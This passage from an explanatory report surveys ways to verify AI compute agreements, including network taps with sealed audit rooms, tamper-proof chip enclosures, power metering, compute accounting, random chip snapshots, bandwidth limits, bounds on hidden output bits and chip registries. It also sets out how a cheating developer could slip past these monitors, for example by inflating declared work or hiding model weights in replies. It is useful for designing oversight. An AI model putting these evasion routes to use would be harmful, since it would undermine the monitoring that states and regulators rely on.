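The verifier now holds hashes of everything that crossed the link, but it can't read the traffic itself. To audit the prover, it picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room in the prover's data centre. The prover delivers the matching traffic to the room. At least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, then each check that the traffic matches the hashes, rerun the declared model on the recorded prompt, compare the result with the recorded reply, and check whether the reply breaks a rule. A verdict leaves the room only if all the systems agree. If they find nothing wrong, the verdict may contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

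Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes that a small, simple device on each side give the powerful chips the prompt but withhold the recorded reply. Without that reply, a compromised chip can't just repeat the answer that would suit the prover.

The rerun has to give exactly the same result, so the prover must record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among the chips, and how many requests the chips handled together at each step. Only the request count, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

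The prover fails the audit if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match the hash. A rerun that gives a different reply is harder to interpret, because a hardware fault can look like cheating, as it can in a sampled training run. Cankaya wants both sides to decide in advance how to investigate such cases, since the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

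Errors also endanger the prover, because a verifier's computer can fail on purpose, which blocks the verdict and leaks information to the verifier. Cankaya counts each failure as one leaked bit and proposes limiting the number of failures. The limit has to be strict, because the choice of which audits fail also carries information. If the limit is ten failures in 1,000 audits, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which ten fail, enough to convey about 78 bits. That is far too little to steal a model, but two such rounds could leak a 128-bit encryption key.

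Network taps make it easier to check that the model in service matches the commitment, mainly because the provider no longer chooses which replies are checked. Every reply that crossed the tapped link has a hash, and any of them can be tested in the room against the committed weights. This includes replies to the developer's own staff if they work outside the monitored area. In the 20,000-chip cluster, engineers who used the undeclared model B to write software would create traffic that the developer could not explain with model A. B's training is harder to catch this way, since little has to leave the building until the training is finished.

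### What the taps require from guards and walls

All of this fails if data can leave by another route. Cankaya assumes that the parties continuously monitor the tap cables, the outer perimeter, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors detect unusual radio signals and sounds, and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors check the splitters and sensors at random. Cankaya treats tamper-evident seals as a useful extra layer, and does not expect anyone to make hardware fully tamper-proof against a capable state in the near future.

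He aims to limit hidden channels, such as those through power lines, to less than about a thousand bits per second, since blocking them completely is much harder. At that rate, smuggling out the 810 gigabytes of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 205 years. The channel could still carry about 30 tokens of text per second, which is enough for a small team to receive answers from a hidden model but not enough to run a large service.

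The design doesn't have to catch every violation, because the prover wants to appear compliant and a single detection can ruin that. A state has reason not to cheat when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

If the loss from getting caught would be ten times the gain from cheating, a detection probability above 10% is enough to deter cheating. For a real treaty, though, estimates of that loss and gain are largely guesswork, and a government that expects a decisive advantage may accept a high risk of detection.

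Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the optical links between the chips would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million, and could record only random samples because these links carry far more data. The estimate for the outside links assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the expected customer traffic, and Cankaya lists the real composition of the traffic as an open question.

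Taps inside the data centre could detect covert training directly, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange intermediate results. But within a rack, these exchanges often run over copper, where a glass splitter can't copy them. To tap copper, the verifier would need help from the maker of the switches or signal repeaters, and Cankaya expects it would be at least a year before anyone could manufacture such taps.

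### Building the monitor around the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a smaller "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can sign statements about them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system erases the signing key and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

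The guarantee processors in different enclosures can exchange signed messages and combine their records. They could then confirm that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit without revealing the exact count. They could also certify that a given set of chips has never trained any model above the limit, which a proof of training cannot show. This certification would not cover chips without the enclosure.

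The processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that passes a limit. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring regular updates, perhaps every three months, and having the chip stop working if its owner skips one. Whoever controls the updates could then shut down other people's data centres. The rules could require a quorum of states to approve changes, and Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

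The weak point of a mutually trusted processor is that all parties have to trust the same chip design, which Cankaya tries to avoid. A secret flaw in that design would affect every chip that used it, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open and the supply chain to be one that everyone can monitor. In Cankaya's audit room, an attacker would have to defeat three independently built systems at once. He advises the field to give mutually trusted processors a much lower priority.

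His system needs guards, sensors and inspectors at every monitored site for as long as the agreement lasts. An enclosure travels with the chip, so it would better suit chips scattered over many small sites, provided it withstands tampering. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

### What power readings reveal

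A power meter records how much electricity a server, a rack or a whole building draws over time. The verifier has to trust its own meters and make sure the machines have no other power supply, such as a battery or generator behind the meter. The prover reveals very little, because the readings contain no weights or text.

Power readings are good at distinguishing busy chips from idle ones. Suppose a chip draws roughly 700 watts at full load and 100 watts when idle. With all 20,000 chips busy, the cluster's chips draw 14 megawatts. If the 8,000 chips used for model B were idle, as the developer claims, the total would be 9.2 megawatts, so the reading would show that the claim is false. If the developer instead said those chips were serving customers, the total might be close to 14 megawatts either way. If B had used only 100 chips, it would have added 0.06 megawatts, about 0.4% of the total,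 which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

The pattern of power use over time also gives some indication of what chips are doing. Chips that train a model together tend to compute at the same moment and then wait for each other's results, so their power use rises and falls in step. When chips serve customers, their load follows demand through the day. According to Cankaya's working paper, Hausenloy and Li built an inspector using the language model Claude. It used power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speed and utilisation to judge whether a machine was training or serving a model, and how large the model was. A prover that controls the software reporting these figures could falsify them, and could also flatten the power curve by running pointless calculations between steps. Cankaya lists resistance to deliberate deception as an open problem for inspectors of this kind.

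Power use is a rough guide even to the amount of computation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and how much depends on the program. If a declared run could plausibly have used anywhere from 30% to 45% of the chips' top speed, the same energy use is consistent with two amounts of work, one 50% larger than the other. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's best achievable efficiency and power use as an unsolved research problem. They would combine power meters with reruns of declared work on a small trusted cluster. The reruns would show what the work was, and the meter readings would put an upper bound on how much other work the chips could have done.

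Power readings cannot identify the data or the model. The same training program draws almost the same power whether it runs on medical articles or on instructions for making pathogens. Power readings can show that a claim about how hard the chips worked is false, but they cannot link that work to C_D or C_M.

### Trust, existing hardware and maturity

| Record | What the verifier has to trust | Use with existing chips | State of development |
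|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | The chip maker, the attested software, and that nobody has broken into the chip | Built into some recent chips, such as the H100 | On sale; pilots with one GPU |
| Network taps | Its own taps, optical parts that both sides inspect, and guards at the site | Possible at the edge; harder on internal links | Designs that use many existing components |
| FlexHEG | One shared processor design, its supply chain and the enclosure | Needs new hardware around the chip | Proposal with open technical problems |
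| Power meters | Its own meters, and that no supply bypasses them | Possible | Meters exist; the analysis is unsolved |

Baker and colleagues compared the options in July 2025 and wrote that many of these technologies had "yet to be built or stress-tested". They thought that security features on the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that insecure chips might need replacing. Devices outside the chip fit existing data centres better.

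Attestation has advanced the furthest since then. Google's pilot protected a commercial model and an unpublished test, but it used only one H100, far less hardware than a training cluster, and did not have to withstand a state that wanted to cheat.

Most of the components needed for network taps have a precedent. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt network. Researchers at Rice University have turned a programmable switch into a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers. According to Cankaya, a version with fixed circuits, which a treaty would probably require, does not exist yet. He also reports that the engineering company Amodo Design has compared tap technologies and is now investigating whether glass splitters work at the speeds of the links inside AI data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster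 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. That estimate excludes the harder job of having hostile experts try to break it.

The better starting point depends on who distrusts whom. A national regulator that is willing to rely on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can ask for attestation reports on chips that companies already own. It would benefit greatly from requiring that the cloud operator and the developer under test be different companies, or that someone independent check the reports. Two rival governments have no supplier they both trust. They could start with network taps on a few data centres that only serve models, which have the least traffic to monitor, and let each other's engineers attack the equipment before either side depends on it.

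## Detecting undeclared work on declared clusters

The developer of the 20,000-chip cluster has declared every chip it owns and proved how it trained model A, but the regulator still needs to know whether the chips did anything else. No commitment covers the claim that they did not. Because a chip can do only a limited amount of work in an hour, the regulator can instead add up the chip-hours used by the declared and checked work. If that work fills all the hours the chips had, they had no time to train model B. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting and describe its goal as showing that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

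### Adding up the chip-hours

Over 90 days, 20,000 chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours. Model A used 12,000 of the chips, or 25.9 million chip-hours, which leaves 17.3 million. To convert these into FLOP, the regulator needs to know the chip's speed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100 from NVIDIA's documentation. Training runs fall well short of the peak. At 40% of peak, a chip-hour provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the remaining hours would be enough for a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the EU's threshold.

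The developer therefore has to explain these hours either as idle time, which can be checked against power readings, or as customer traffic, which the regulator can check by rerunning a sample.

The sum will never be exact, because chips break down, wait for data and restart after crashes. Suppose the regulator can establish the total work to within 5%. For 20,000 chips over 90 days, the unexplained part is then about 2.2 million chip-hours, the full-time work of 1,000 chips, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the unexplained part grows with the size of the fleet and with time. With the same 5% error, a developer with 64,000 chips could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and one with 20,000 chips could do it in about 290 days. To rule out a hidden run of that size on 500,000 chips over 90 days, the error would have to be below about 0.6%.

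### Inflated declarations

A developer could close the gap on paper by declaring more work than its chips did, for example by counting the same work several times. Suppose it runs ten experiments that share the first 90% of their training steps. It trains the shared part once and finishes it in ten ways, which takes 1.9 runs' worth of chip-hours, but it declares ten complete runs. Every segment the regulator repeats will match, because the developer did carry out that training.

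The regulator can find the copies by comparing checkpoint hashes across all the declared runs and counting each distinct piece once. The developer might then disguise the copies by reordering the units inside each network, which changes the files but not what the network computes. Requiring starting weights to be generated from a seed fixed in advance would expose this, since the reordered weights would not match any seed.

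A subtler version of the same trick is possible when serving customers. Many requests begin with the same hidden instructions, and a provider can process these once and reuse the result. If 10,000 tokens of instructions precede every 1,000-token conversation, counting all 11,000 tokens for each request overstates the work by up to a factor of eleven. Baker and colleagues outline ways to account for operations that a prover duplicates like this.

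The developer could also exaggerate how inefficient its declared work was. Training A took about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It ran at 40% of peak speed on 12,000 chips, but the developer could say that it ran at 24% on all 20,000, which gives the same total and leaves no chips for B. The proof of training passes either way because it covers the calculation, not its speed. Rerunning a segment on the same type of chip would reveal the higher speed, unless the developer had padded the declared code with needless waiting and secretly run a faster version. The regulator therefore has to count declared work at the speed a competent engineer could have reached, and predicting that speed is the same unsolved problem that limits the use of power readings.

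### What a power meter leaves unexplained

Every operation uses energy, so a trusted power meter should limit how much undeclared work an operator can hide behind an inflated declaration. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much an operator could still hide, assuming that the meter is perfect, the declared work really ran, and the verifier knows which number format that work used.

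The same operation can use different amounts of energy, which makes hidden work harder to detect. On an NVIDIA A100, 16-bit matrix multiplications took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, mostly depending on the numbers involved. Multiplying by zero, for instance, switches few transistors. A cheating developer can choose numbers that need little energy for its declared work, but the verifier has to allow for numbers that need more, since an honest developer might have used them. The developer can spend the difference on hidden work, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation in an 8-bit format.

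Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a share of what the chip could do if it ran at peak speed in the declared format the whole time. With h for the share of this capacity that the declared work uses, the limit is

hidden work ≤ the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ

The first expression is the energy limit. The three values of r are the energies per operation given above, and b covers uncertainty about the power the chip draws when it isn't computing. The second expression is the time limit, where γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. For 8-bit work hidden behind 16-bit work, γ is 2. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, the energy limit is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, both about 1.16. This is the worst case, because less declared work would lower the energy limit and more would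 lower the time limit.

A limit of 1.16 means the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to more than the chip's whole capacity. A real cheater may not be able to combine all the choices the bound assumes. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of workloads that used the same energy, one honest and one with hidden 8-bit work, and hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The next table shows how further knowledge or assumptions lower the upper limit, with each row adding to the ones above it.

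| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the real language-model code that the team tested | 0.071 |
| The chip kept its program and data in memory throughout | 0.059 |

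The second row depends on a measurement that no verifier can make today, because an outside meter doesn't show the chip's clock speed. Without that measurement, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. The third row is an assumption about the cheater that the verifier can't confirm by observation.

Kimpson and colleagues tested one type of GPU, read its energy use from an on-chip sensor, and gave no version of the formula for a whole facility. As a rough guide, 0.059 of the 20,000-chip cluster's peak capacity would be about 9 × 10²⁴ operations over 90 days. That is three times the figure for a 5% error, partly because the paper counts capacity at peak speed rather than at the 40% of peak that training might reach.

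### Inspecting randomly chosen chips

Shavit's scheme checks what the chips were holding in memory, so it doesn't depend on totals. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip interrupts the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of the copy on the chip or sends it, signed, to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register, check their serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.
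3. For each logged hash, the developer has to supply a training transcript that would produce those weights.
4. A cluster trusted by both sides reruns parts of the transcript and checks whether the training followed the rules.

The inspectors are there because an owner can tamper with chips in its own building, and most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find.

To catch a forbidden run with probability p, the verifier has to inspect s chips every Tₘ days, where

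s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

Here H is the size of the run in FLOP, T its length in days, a the FLOP that one chip can do per day, C the number of chips the developer owns, and f the average number of snapshots per chip per day. H / aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression with e is the chance that the chip logged at least one snapshot during the run. At an average of one snapshot every ten days, that chance is 95% for a 30-day run.

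Shavit considers a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the EU's threshold. Finishing it in a year would take at least 314 H100s. If the developer owned 100,000 of them, the verifier would need 771 inspections a year to catch the run with 90% probability within 30 days of its end. This guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the first part of a forbidden run looks like one from a permitted run. Shavit therefore proposes setting the detection threshold at half the legal limit.

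The chance of detection is much higher in the running example, because 40% of the cluster trained B. After 90 days, almost all of those chips would have logged a snapshot, so inspecting five random chips would find at least one with 92% probability. The developer would have to produce a transcript for weights it had never declared, or refuse, which Shavit would treat as a sign of guilt. If the developer instead spread B over all 20,000 chips and trained it for 5% of the time, it could stay within the 5% accounting error, but each chip would log 0.45 snapshots of B on average, and inspecting ten chips would find one with about 99% probability.

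A developer can't evade this scheme by counting work twice or overstating inefficiency, since neither changes what was in memory at a random moment. The developer would have to hide the weights. The firmware needs their location in memory, so Shavit suggests recording the region that the developer names, along with the compiled program. Inspectors can then check later whether the program kept the weights there.

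Nobody has a provably secure way to detect a false transcript, although a verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Chips also do non-AI work, such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot reliably recognise. Until firmware can do so, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them.

### Limits on bandwidth and wiped memory

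A verifier can also try to make undeclared training impractical, regardless of the chip-hours the developer declares. Chips that train a model together must combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes, after every step. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the gradients are about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a 1,000-token reply is a few kilobytes. Limiting traffic between groups of chips can therefore slow training while letting replies through. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, although inspectors would need to check the cables.

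If each group can send and receive 10 megabytes per second, sending a full set of gradients would take 22.5 hours, whereas a training step normally takes about a second. B's 8,000 chips would form about 62 groups and complete roughly one step a day. The limit can apply only to chips that the developer says are serving customers, because the 12,000 chips that train A need their fast links. The verifier still has to use accounting or snapshots for the chips that train A.

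Newer training methods need much less communication. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends a compressed summary of the changes. If the groups exchanged summaries every 100 steps and compressed them to a hundredth of their size, each exchange would take about 14 minutes, and training would take nine times as long as without the limit, instead of 80,000 times. These numbers are illustrative, and heavy compression can make the model learn less well. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses one such method as a test case because it threatens the assumption behind the limits.

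Groups that seldom communicate have to keep their progress in memory, which is a reason to wipe that memory regularly. Cankaya's design includes memory wiping as an extra defence. One way is to fill the memory with random data and then ask for a hash of those data combined with a fresh number. Random data can't be compressed, so the chips can answer in time only if they have overwritten everything else. Afterwards, the developer may load only weights from an approved list. If the verifier wiped a group's memory every day, saving B's weights over the slow link would take 22.5 hours and loading them would take as long again, so the developer couldn't carry a large training run from one day to the next.

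The verifier would need its own fast connection for the wipe, because filling the main memory of 128 H100s, about 10 terabytes, would take 12 days over the slow link at 10 megabytes per second. It would also have to wipe the servers' ordinary memory and either wipe or remove their disks.

Cankaya also suggests memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence. The verifier could request a hash of a random part of memory at a random time, and later check it against what the declared work would have left there. A chip that also held the weights of B would have less room for the declared contents and might not fetch the missing contents before the deadline.

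### Limiting what can leave unexplained

The developer trains B to use the result, so a verifier can also concentrate on what leaves the cluster. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system that records commitments to all traffic and audits random outputs, much as the network taps would. In this system, however, the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts each audited output well. The recomputation can happen in an enclosure that either side controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

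The better the verifier can predict an output, the less room the output has for hidden results. The permitted computation assigns a probability to every possible output. If the verifier accepts only outputs with probability at least 2⁻ᴮ, it can accept at most 2ᴮ different outputs, because the probabilities add up to 1. Choosing one of 2ᴮ possibilities conveys at most B bits, so an accepted output can hide at most B bits. For a reply of many tokens, the verifier checks that the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens is at most B, where p is the probability that the permitted computation gives to each token.

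For example, a verifier that knows nothing about the reply must treat all 100,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary as equally likely, so each token can carry 16.6 bits. If the verifier knows the model but not the random numbers behind its choices, the figure might be 1 bit. If it also knows the random numbers, it can assign 99.9% probability to the token it expects and divide the remaining 0.1% among the others. An honest service that differs from the expected token once in 1,000 times because of rounding would then average about 0.028 bits per token. The next table shows how long a cluster that sends out a million tokens per second would take to smuggle out B's 810 gigabytes of weights in its replies.

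| What the verifier can predict | Hidden bits per token | Time to send B's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6 | 4.5 days |
| The model's probabilities | 1 | 75 days |
| The model's choice of token, apart from rounding | 0.028 | 7.3 years |

These figures are averages over all the traffic. A verifier that checks only a sample would miss a few replies packed with hidden data, so the developer could send slightly more than these figures. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies a related threat, in which an attacker who controls a server tries to steal a model's weights by hiding them in the model's output.

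The method doesn't show that B was never trained, because the developer could still overstate A's inefficiency and train B on the spare chips. The developer would struggle to move B's weights to another site or offer B to the public. But at 0.028 bits per token, the million tokens per second could still carry 28,000 hidden bits per second, enough for tens of thousands of answers from B every day. If the undeclared work produces an idea for a better training method, the developer may need to get only a page of text out.

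### Training that looks like inference

Inference, the use of a model to answer requests, is now part of training. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and only a small part into updating the weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that limits on communication might not slow this kind of training much. A developer could generate attempts on 95% of its computing power under full inspection and covertly update the weights on the other 5%.

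In the running example, the developer could use 7,600 of the 8,000 chips to run model A on coding problems, declare this work as ordinary requests, and train B on the replies using the other 400 chips, which it might keep at another site. The chip-hours would add up, the replies would match when rerun, and the snapshots would contain A's weights. The replies are also small enough to pass a bandwidth limit, and A predicts them perfectly.

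Such a developer is at a disadvantage, because reinforcement learning works best when the latest version of the model generates the attempts, and the inspected chips may load only approved weights. The chips would have to keep using the old version or receive each update in a form small enough to escape notice. The verifier can also examine what the declared inference was for. Thousands of attempts at the same coding problems, all from one customer, look different from ordinary use. Cankaya regards the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. He proposes that the audit room screen sampled requests for such use, and expects that a system able to do this would also detect undeclared models.

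*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, also from ICML 2026, uses a difference between inference and large training runs. A reply depends on a fixed model, a short prompt and a small amount of computation, while the result of a training run depends on all the data and steps that came before it. If a prover can show that its work divides into small, separate pieces, as replies do, it could demonstrate without revealing its secrets that it isn't doing a large training run on the same chips. This would address the case where B's training steps are passed off as replies. It seems less suited to the 95–5 split, because the attempts really are inference.

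### Fine-tuned and distilled models

All four methods work best against large runs, but a developer can produce a capable model without a large run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for staying below a training compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when answering. A capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model generates many answers and reasons for longer.

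On the running example's chips, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or 1.6% of the cluster's capacity. A 5% accounting error would hide this much computation. A distilled model, which learns to imitate a larger one, might need only 10²³ FLOP, which 32 chips could perform in 90 days.

Shavit's scheme requires many inspections at this scale, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10²³ FLOP) in a fleet of 100,000 H100s would take 24,300 inspections a year, about one for every four chips. Shavit accepts that the scheme does not cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of large models, and that either can produce dangerous models.

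Bandwidth limits between groups don't stop a run that fits inside one group. In 90 days, 128 chips can do about 4 × 10²³ FLOP without sending gradients to another group. Wiping the memory every day would interrupt such a run, but not a fine-tune that finishes within a day. If a developer fine-tunes A with LoRA and the added matrices take up 500 megabytes, they pass through a 10-megabyte-per-second link in 50 seconds. Sending them out of the cluster hidden in well-predicted replies, at 28,000 bits per second, would take less than two days.

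Cankaya concludes that because totals are weak evidence, a verifier needs evidence of each workload, detailed enough to identify every forward pass (one run of the data through the model). Fine-tuning A on 30 chips for a week is a tiny share of the cluster's work, but its forward passes match no declared model. The verifier's chance of finding one depends on how many passes it samples. Rules on which models may be in service could also catch the fine-tuned model later, when the developer uses it.

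### Deterrence and false alarms

None of these methods can find every violation, but the verifier may not need to if the developer wants to appear compliant. Shavit and Cankaya both call such a party a covert adversary. If each of 500 independent audits a year had a 1% chance of exposing an ongoing violation, the chance that at least one would expose it is 99.3%. The developer's expected penalty would then be almost the full penalty for getting caught.

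The audits may not be independent, though. Cankaya points out that a state can build a replica of the monitoring system, practise on it in secret, and use only the attacks that work reliably. An attack that defeats one audit is then likely to defeat all 500. This is a reason to combine methods that fail in different ways, such as snapshots, power readings and traffic records, because each would require a separate attack.

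False alarms weaken the argument further, because a cheater who is caught can blame a hardware fault. The condition for deterrence then gains a factor and becomes

probability of an alarm × probability that the verifier can show it was cheating × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If the penalty were ten times the gain from cheating but only one alarm in ten led to a finding of guilt, a cheater who was always detected would still be no worse off on average. If a verifier runs 10,000 audits a year and hardware faults cause 0.1% of them to fail, it should expect ten failures a year. A violation that caused two more would bring the total to 12, but chance alone would produce 12 or more in about 30% of years.

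The most direct remedy is to remove the innocent explanations for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that if the request count is logged, as the audit-room design also requires, a provider can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. Chips can still malfunction, so after a mismatch the verifier could sample more records from the same chip and period. A random fault would usually produce one mismatched record, while a large undeclared workload would produce many.

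Power readings don't allow such a clean test. A verifier that accepts every power total an honest developer might produce never falsely accuses anyone, but it also misses all the hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues calculated. If it sets a stricter limit, it will catch more cheaters but also accuse some honest developers whose declared work used numbers that take more power to process.

Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system before it goes into use, so that they know which faults to expect and how often. After an alarm, the investigation procedure they agree on would require more disclosure at each step until they could tell whether error or cheating caused it. He cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. The procedure would work best against large violations. A developer that fine-tunes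 one small model a year may cause so few failures that they never stand out from ordinary faults.

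## Detecting undeclared clusters

Every check described so far starts from a building the verifier knows about. The developer of the 20,000-chip cluster could secretly own a second cluster of the same size, and no proof it supplies can rule this out. The developer could publish a Merkle root over a list of its chips' serial numbers and prove that a given chip is on the list, but it could not prove that the list is complete.

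Designs for monitoring known data centres do not address undeclared clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope. In an online discussion of Cankaya's system, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, one reply calls hidden data centres a "very important, upstream problem" with solutions that are more political than technical. Evidence of undeclared clusters has to come from outside the prover's own statements, such as from chip makers' sales figures or signs of the buildings, electricity and cooling that a cluster needs.

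### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers can spread training over many sites and partly because so few companies make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips need. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier chips infeasible today. Their proposed regime would track every new chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored site, and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track.

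A chip registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location. If the makers committed to the serial numbers they had produced, and every owner declared which of those chips it held, the verifier could look for numbers that nobody claimed. The commitment would help the verifier check that the declarations are complete, because the list comes from the makers rather than the developer. It would help less if the maker were in the prover's own country, since the verifier would then need inspectors in the factory.

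The registry leads to a simple balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips found − chips scrapped

Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips produced worldwide at 20.2 million. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20,200,000 | Assumed to be zero |
| Found at declared sites | 19,500,000 | 0.5%, or 97,500 |
| Failed and scrapped | 400,000 | 10%, or 40,000 |
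| Missing | 300,000 | Up to 137,500 |

The verifier would know that between 162,500 and 437,500 chips were missing. Even if the last row had been zero, the errors would be large enough to hide almost seven clusters of 20,000 chips. One such cluster is only 0.1% of all the chips made, so the balance alone could rule it out only if the combined error were below 0.1%.

Owners could easily hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped. In the example, overstating the number of failures by 5% would hide 20,000 chips. The rules could require owners to hand in dead chips so that inspectors can check the serial numbers. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

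A smuggled chip shows up in the balance as missing, but the balance doesn't show which country it went to. If resellers have already lost track of 80,000 chips, a state that diverts another 20,000 can blame the resellers.

Today's records are much worse than those in the example. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, although nobody suggests that one owner has them all.

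It is also easier to find out who owns the chips than which building houses them. Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres covers sites that house about 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI deliberately looked only at facilities large enough to confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a fuller search would find more.

### Random inspection

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose a developer lists 100,000 chips at its declared sites but has moved 20,000 of them to a hidden building. If inspectors pick 20 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be missing.

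The same method is less decisive when the verifier doesn't know whom to suspect. If 20,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips are not at their registered locations, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and will include three on average. But if clerks also entered 0.1% of the records wrongly, the sample would contain about three honest mistakes, and inspectors would have to follow up all six or so cases. Honest mistakes should be scattered over many owners, while diverted chips are likely to trace back to a few buyers.

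Chip inspections must come as a surprise, because an owner who knows the date can bring the chips back for the day or show the same chips at two sites in one week. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises this objection to a bill before the US Congress. The House committee version lists "periodic" audits at the buyer's approved site as one way to comply. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" does not require random or short-notice visits, which are normal in nuclear inspections.

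Scher and Thiergart say physical inspection could start immediately if governments let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. Inspection would not help with chips that were never registered.

### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can also supply evidence of its location remotely. As in attestation, the chip signs a fresh random number from a server, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so

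distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. If someone had smuggled it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of delay-based checks on NVIDIA H100s.

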